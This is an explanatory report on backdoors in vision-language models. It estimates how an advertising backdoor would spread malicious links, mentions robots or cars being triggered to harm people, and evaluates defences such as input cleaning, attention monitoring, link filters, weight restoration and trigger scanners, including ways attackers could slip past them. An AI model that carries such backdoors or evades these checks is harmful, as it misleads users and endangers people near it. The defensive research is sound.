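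Cars are less exposed than the experiments might suggest, even though NVIDIA published an open driving model for researchers, Alpamayo-R1, in December 2025. One reason is that a carmaker tests a model for many hours before selling it. In the experiments by Ni and colleagues, the backdoor activated without its trigger up to 3.7% of the time. If a car made one decision a second, that rate would produce about 130 dangerous commands an hour, so a test drive would expose the backdoor. A more careful attacker could lower the rate, but would still have to get past the braking system.

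Robots have a more open supply chain. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, published the weights of its vision-language-action model π0 in February 2025 for others to fine-tune. Tran and Nguyen imagine a robot that is told to fetch something and instead throws the nearest object at its user. The simulated household agents described earlier often failed at ordinary chores. Such failures can also stop an attack, for example when a robot drops the knife before reaching the sofa, but this protection would disappear as robots improve.

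### One million queries a day

Suppose, for illustration, that a general assistant with an advertising backdoor receives one million image queries a day. If 2% of them show food, the trigger concept, and 10% of those ask for a recommendation, then 2,000 queries a day meet the trigger conditions. At an attack success rate of 90%, the assistant would send out 1,800 malicious links a day.

The other 998,000 queries should produce no links, but with a false activation rate of 0.1% they produce about 1,000. More than a third of all the links are therefore false activations. Some people who ask what a road sign means and get an advertisement for food will complain.

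A rate of 0.1% is small but not implausible. Yao and colleagues' fine-tuned models placed 78% to 99% of their advertisements correctly, but 12% to 28% of the queries in their data met the trigger condition. Only 0.2% do here, so the same model would have far more chances to make a mistake. In their smaller test, requests for non-food recommendations produced the advertisement about 2% of the time. If a tenth of the 980,000 queries without food ask for a recommendation, that rate would add 1,960 stray links a day, more than the intended ones.

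A company that runs the whole service could find the malicious links quickly. An employee who read 1,000 random answers would have about a 94% chance of seeing at least one of the roughly 2,800 links. Searching the logs would be even easier, because the same unfamiliar address would appear thousands of times a day.

Suppose the same million queries go to a thousand small apps built on the same downloaded checkpoint. Each app receives 1,000 queries a day and sends out about two intended links and one stray. The total harm is the same, but no single developer has much reason to be suspicious, and nobody adds up the links across apps. If the model runs on users' phones, there may be no logs to search.

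If users click one in every hundred links, the attacker gets about 28 visits a day, including visits from stray links. If the apps fetch every link to show a preview, the attacker's server receives 2,800 requests a day.

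## Detecting, blocking and removing these backdoors

A company that runs a VLM can try to stop a payload by cleaning the image before the model receives it, monitoring the model as it runs, or checking the answer before anyone acts on it. It can also scan or repair the weights, which takes more effort but protects every later query. Researchers developed most of these defences against triggers added to the input and payloads that never change, and have rarely tested them on backdoors that respond to an ordinary photograph of a dog or a meal.

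### Cleaning the image

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. The rebuilt picture keeps the main shapes and colours but loses fine detail, which may include a faint trigger. Shen and colleagues used an autoencoder to clean the images given to backdoored models. Five attacks with pixel triggers became far less effective on all three captioning datasets, but their own attack, Concept-Thresholding Poisoning, kept working. If the trigger is a concept such as a dog, the rebuilt picture still shows it, and removing the dog would also stop the model from describing it.

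Pixel triggers can be harder to remove than this suggests. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried five cleaning methods, including a simple blur, on LLaVA-1.5. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for captions of COCO photographs. The last column shows results for CleanSight, their own defence, which works inside the model.

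| Attack | No defence | Blur | Best of the five cleaning methods | CleanSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image patch | 99.2% | 84.8% | 27.0% | 0% |
| Second picture blended into the image | 99.6% | 97.3% | 65.2% | 0% |
| Slight warping of the image | 98.8% | 99.2% | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| TrojVLM | 100% | 98.8% | 77.7% | 0% |
| VLOOD | 100% | 99.6% | 85.2% | 0.4% |

The best cleaning method also differs from row to row, and a company that doesn't know the trigger can't tell which one to use.

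It isn't clear why the two studies got different results. Zhang and colleagues poisoned half of their 3,000 training examples, which may have produced backdoors that survive more distortion. Shen and colleagues' autoencoder may also have changed the pictures more. Their chart gives success rates but not caption quality, so it doesn't show whether the cleaning made the captions worse.

Cleaning an input can set off a backdoor. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a method that shifts and resizes parts of the input cut the caption score on clean images from 131.5 to 72.4. They found that the model often produced the payload on these images, apparently because the distortion had created something that resembled the trigger.

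### Looking for answers that stay the same

If a trigger forces a fixed answer, the rest of the picture hardly matters. STRIP-P, which Tran and Nguyen adapted from a defence for image classifiers, uses this to find triggered images. It mixes the user's image I with another image J in equal parts,

I′ = 0.5 × I + 0.5 × J

and asks the model the same question about the mixture. It does this with five different images. When the user's image is clean, the answers should vary, because each mixture shows something different. When it contains a strong trigger, they should stay much the same. In one of Tran and Nguyen's examples, all five mixtures produced the sentence "This is a bomb".

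To compare the answers automatically, STRIP-P calculates the perplexity of each one. Perplexity is a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text:

PPL = exp(average of −log p over the tokens)

Tran and Nguyen write in their main text that clean images give perplexities that vary widely, while triggered images give consistently low ones. The algorithm in their supplement averages the five perplexities and does not measure their variation, so anyone who implements the method has to choose between the two versions.

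STRIP-P separated nearly all triggered images from clean ones for two attacks, AnyDoor and Shadowcast. Tran and Nguyen show this in charts but don't give an error rate. The check takes a lot of compute because the model has to answer six times for every query.

Mixing images may work less well on the backdoors that suit an advertiser. If the payload is one sentence after a correct description, most of the answer will still change with the mixture. Mixing could also weaken a concept trigger. For example, a half-transparent dog might fail to activate the backdoor, so the payload would disappear and the image would pass as clean. Tran and Nguyen's tests don't cover either case.

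### Monitoring the model's attention

CleanSight needs only the original image. As a VLM writes each token, its attention mechanism gives a weight to every vector in the input, and these weights control how much each vector contributes. Zhang and colleagues found that triggered images drew unusually large weights, at the expense of the user's question. CleanSight therefore calculates

S = (attention on the image) / (attention on the question)

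in many parts of the model's middle layers. It compares the results with those for 200 clean examples and flags any input more unusual than 99% of them. For a flagged input, it makes the model ignore the image vectors with the most attention and then lets it finish the answer.

Across six attacks and four datasets, CleanSight reduced the ASR to at most 4.7%. Removing 90% of the image vectors at random left the ASR at nearly 100%, so CleanSight's success depended on which vectors it removed. Ordinary performance usually changed little, but with VLOOD the caption score fell from 104 to 86 in one test, and the accuracy on questions fell from 67% to 53% in another.

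By design, the threshold flags about 1% of clean images. An assistant that receives a million image queries a day would have about 10,000 false alarms. So a company could let CleanSight correct answers automatically, but could not have staff review every alarm.

All six attacks add something to the image. A dog used as a trigger concept may be harder to flag, because a normal model also gives a lot of attention to a dog when someone asks about it. Customers of a closed model can't use CleanSight because they have no access to the model's attention weights.

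### Removing improbable words

ONION-R checks the finished answer. Tran and Nguyen adapted it from ONION, a defence that looks for out-of-place words in users' prompts. A separate language model, LLaMA-2, calculates the perplexity of the answer s with and without each word:

Fᵢ = PPL(s) − PPL(s without word i)

A large positive value means that the answer becomes much more natural when word i is gone. ONION-R then works as follows:

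1. If the perplexity of the whole answer is below a threshold, it leaves the answer alone.
2. Otherwise, it removes the word with the largest F and calculates all the values again.
3. It stops when the remaining values are all positive or all negative, the pattern Tran and Nguyen found in normal sentences.
4. It deletes anything left between the first and last words that it removed, so that no fragment of the payload survives.

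In one example, ONION-R removed the phrase "bad model with backdoor injected" from the start of a caption and left intact the description of a black dog chasing a white one. ONION-R reduced TrojVLM's attack success rate from 98.2% to 1.8% and VLOOD's from 93.2% to 2.9%.

These attacks were easy to filter because the payload was a stock phrase that made no sense where it appeared. The slogans in *Hidden Ads* are grammatical and suit a request for a recommendation, so a language model probably wouldn't rate them as improbable. It also wouldn't flag "a cat is lying on the grass" when the picture shows a dog. ONION-R might also delete drug names, serial numbers and genuine web addresses from a correct answer, since they are improbable too.

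Answers that vary with the image are generally harder for both STRIP-P and ONION-R to catch.

### Checking links

Software can check a link without knowing what triggered it, or even that the model has a backdoor. The simplest check is an allow-list of approved domains. A program finds every web address in the answer and removes those whose domain isn't on the list. A parcel company's support assistant may need only a handful of domains. If an attacker's domain isn't among them, the program will remove every link to it. In the earlier formula for harmful events, this brings b, the share of payloads that a check blocks, close to one.

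A general assistant recommends pages from all over the web, so an allow-list would block too much. It can instead use a reputation check, which looks up the domain in a database of known malicious sites and may also take the domain's age into account. This is weaker than an allow-list because a new malicious site may not be in the database yet. Because a page can change after the model links to it, the check should run both when the model writes the link and when the user clicks it.

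Even an allow-list can let malicious links through. Some trusted sites have addresses that forward visitors to any other site, as link shorteners do, so a link that begins with an approved domain can lead to a malicious page. Other trusted sites host files or pages that anyone can upload. A filter can follow the link to check where it leads, but the attacker's server may send the filter to a harmless page and the user to a malicious one. Following the link also contacts that server, which could leak information from the conversation if the address contains any.

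A filter can only block a link it recognises. Fogel and colleagues' altered chat templates could make a model encode a link or hide it in the structure of the answer. In *Hidden Ads*, the model names a website within a sentence, and a user can type that name into a browser even if the app removes every clickable link.

In a stricter design, the model chooses from a numbered list of search results or approved pages, and ordinary software inserts the address. The model never writes an address itself, so one that exists only in its weights can't become a link. The model could still choose the attacker's page, but the attacker would first have to get the page onto that list.

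No comparable check exists for a false description or a plausible slogan without a web address. A company could ask a second VLM from a different supplier about the same picture, but even two models without backdoors will often disagree, and someone would have to decide which was right.

### Telling or retraining the model to stop

Yao and colleagues tried two general defences on their InternVL3 model with the food backdoor. The first was an instruction, placed before the user's question, that told the model to filter out such content. It barely lowered the attack's F1 score (success rate and precision combined), from 0.97 to 0.96.

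The second was to fine-tune the model on clean examples. With 100 examples, the F1 score stayed above 0.94, but the model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 82% to 73%. With 1,000 examples, the F1 score was still 0.68 after one pass through the data, and accuracy had fallen to 56%.

With 500 examples, the backdoor seemed to fade and then returned. The F1 score dropped to 0.50 after the first pass and rose to between 0.83 and 0.85 in the next two. Yao and colleagues suggest that the first pass disrupts the whole model, and that the backdoor recovers along with the model's other abilities. A developer who tested the model only after the first pass would think the treatment was working.

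They also point out that clean data contains no examples that pair a triggered query with an ordinary answer, so nothing in it contradicts the backdoor. Such examples might work better, but the defender would need to know or guess the trigger to write them.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from the small amount of data rather than from the attempt to remove the backdoor. In a separate test, Yao and colleagues trained the backdoored model on a quarter of their usual data, about 800 examples, and its accuracy was just 52%. A company with a large and varied clean dataset might therefore lose less accuracy, but it could still fail to remove the backdoor.

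### Restoring the original weights

*Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a repair method that works much better, within limits. The method, Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR), applies to backdoors in the connector and relies on the paper's finding that a backdoored connector is more sensitive to small changes than a clean one. PSR uses 256 clean examples to find the output channels where small changes do the most damage, then resets a fixed share of them (30% in the Qwen3-VL captioning tests) to their values in the original public model.

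The table gives the ASR for COCO captions. "Random restoration" means resetting the same number of channels without choosing them.

| Model and attack | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Random restoration | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, small patch | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, blended picture | 95.4% | 0% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, TrojVLM | 93.5% | 93.5% | 3.4% | 1.6% |
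| LLaVA-1.5, VLOOD | 98.7% | 98.7% | 34.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, small patch | 99.3% | 99.3% | 53.5% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL, blended picture | 91.7% | 0% | 16.4% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, TrojVLM | 97.4% | 97.3% | 67.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, VLOOD | 91.5% | 91.8% | 22.4% | 0% |

Clean fine-tuning either removed a backdoor completely or left it intact, and the defender can't know in advance which will happen. In one question-answering test, it removed the backdoor but reduced the model's accuracy from 80.4% to 0.2%.

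PSR left an ASR of at most 1.7% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. It usually reduced performance only slightly. For example, the caption score for the patch attack on Qwen3-VL fell from 128.4 to 124.4. The main exception was again VLOOD, where LLaVA's question-answering accuracy fell from 41.6% to 26.6%. Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and trained against it, and the ASR after repair was still at most 2.9%.

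On LLaVA, resetting random channels worked nearly as well against three of the four attacks in the table. Much of the benefit there must come from having a trusted copy of the original weights. Choosing the right channels mattered more on Qwen3-VL. Resetting the whole connector would certainly remove these backdoors, but it would also discard what the model had learned in fine-tuning, and the caption score fell to 68.8 when this was done.

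PSR assumes that the attacker changed only the connector. Yao and colleagues' fine-tuned models store the backdoor in the language model, so PSR would leave it in place. Liu and colleagues mention another defence, BYE (2025), which uses attention patterns to find suspicious examples in the fine-tuning data. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) presents another way to repair a backdoored model.

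### Reconstructing the trigger from the weights

A scanner could protect many people at once if it found backdoored models before anyone downloaded them. Microsoft described one in February 2026. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the payload, and it relies on the tendency of backdoored text models to memorise their poisoned examples more strongly than their clean ones. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the accompanying paper, gives the steps:

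1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings, and the model often reproduces pieces of its training data.
2. It collects the fragments of text that recur most often.
3. It places each fragment ahead of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The later words pay little attention to the fragment, the output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
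4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a fixed payload and five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with such a small sample, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 23% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval). Even a 1% rate would wrongly flag about 33,000 of the 3.27 million public model repositories that Düzgün counted on Hugging Face.

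The scanner mainly assumes that the trigger is a fixed string of text. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is fixed too, and that the company has not yet explored multimodal models. If the trigger is a dog in a photograph, the third step has no string to reconstruct. The first step might still help, because a VLM trained on hundreds of copies of the same slogan could reproduce it without any picture. A scanner could then find the payload without finding the trigger, but this is a guess.

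*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that finds the general subject of a trigger. For a model that repeats a hostile sentence after a marker containing the word "deployment", the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them activated the backdoor. For another model, which drops its refusals when a request sits between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. Both are text models. In a VLM whose trigger is a concept such as food, a similar hint could be enough to activate the backdoor, since a tester who suspects food can upload pictures of meals.

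### How many tests are enough?

Without a scanner, a buyer can test the model on ordinary queries and look for anything strange. Suppose that 0.2% of ordinary queries contain the trigger and the backdoor succeeds 90% of the time. The chance that 1,000 random tests produce the payload at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.002 × 0.9)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 83%

Raising the chance of finding the backdoor to 95% takes about 1,660 random tests, and raising it to 99% takes about 2,560. If the trigger is a secret patch, the chance is practically zero. Even if one picture in a billion contained something similar, 1,000 tests would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding the backdoor. More random testing won't solve that, so the buyer has to rely on false activations or on another defence.

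The reviewer also has to notice the payload when the model produces it. A program can quickly search 1,000 answers for web addresses, but to find a wrong name, someone has to compare each answer with its picture. If the reviewer misses half of the payloads, the chance of finding at least one falls from 83% to 59%.

A systematic test can do better than a random one. Suppose the buyer lists 100 common subjects and five kinds of request, such as a description or a recommendation, and tests each of the 500 combinations twice, which is also 1,000 tests. If one of the combinations is the trigger and each test of it has a 10% chance of failing to produce the payload, the chance of seeing the payload at least once is 1 − 0.1², or 99%. A backdoor that responds to an unlisted subject will pass.

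If 1,000 random tests produce no payload, the buyer can be 95% confident that the payload appears in fewer than about 0.3% of ordinary queries. A service with a million queries a day could still output up to about 3,000 payloads a day. The 0.3% limit doesn't apply to queries from an attacker who knows the trigger.

### Checking where the model came from

Provenance checks don't depend on the trigger. Zhang and colleagues note that the vision encoders and language models inside many open VLMs are public, so a defender can compare those parts of a download with the official release. If only the connector differs, any backdoor in the weights must be there, and a repair such as PSR is worth trying. If the language model differs, the user has to trust whoever fine-tuned it, because honest fine-tuning also changes the weights and a difference doesn't prove that there is a backdoor.

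The comparison should also cover the chat template and any code. An attacker may change these after the upload, as happened in one of the campaigns Düzgün found. A developer can guard against this by keeping a copy of the exact version that passed the tests, or by recording its checksum and rejecting any file that doesn't match. This also stops software from silently downloading a different model after someone takes over an abandoned account name.

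None of this helps if the original publisher is the attacker or the model is closed. Microsoft recommends using its scanner as part of a wider defence that includes a secure build process and monitoring of the deployed model.

### Limiting what an output can do

A company can also assume that some payloads will get through and limit the damage. An app can show links as plain text, turn off automatic previews and let the user decide whether to open a page. This keeps c, the share of payloads that anyone or anything acts on, from rising to one, though it doesn't make the links safe. Similarly, a company can give a model that runs a software agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that compares train times doesn't need to install programs or use a saved bank card.

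The software can ask the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse. The request should come from ordinary software, not from the model. After a wrong click like those in Ye and colleagues' attack, the model's summary could describe the intended booking while the form contained another. If the program reads the date and price from the form itself, a user who wanted Friday will see "Saturday" before paying. People tend to approve requests automatically when they get too many, so it makes sense to reserve them for payments, installations and messages to other people.

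A car or robot often can't wait for someone to approve a movement, so it needs a separate controller that limits speed and force and stops the machine when a sensor detects a person in its path. That controller must not take its information from the VLM, because a backdoored model trained to drive at a pedestrian could also report that the road is clear.
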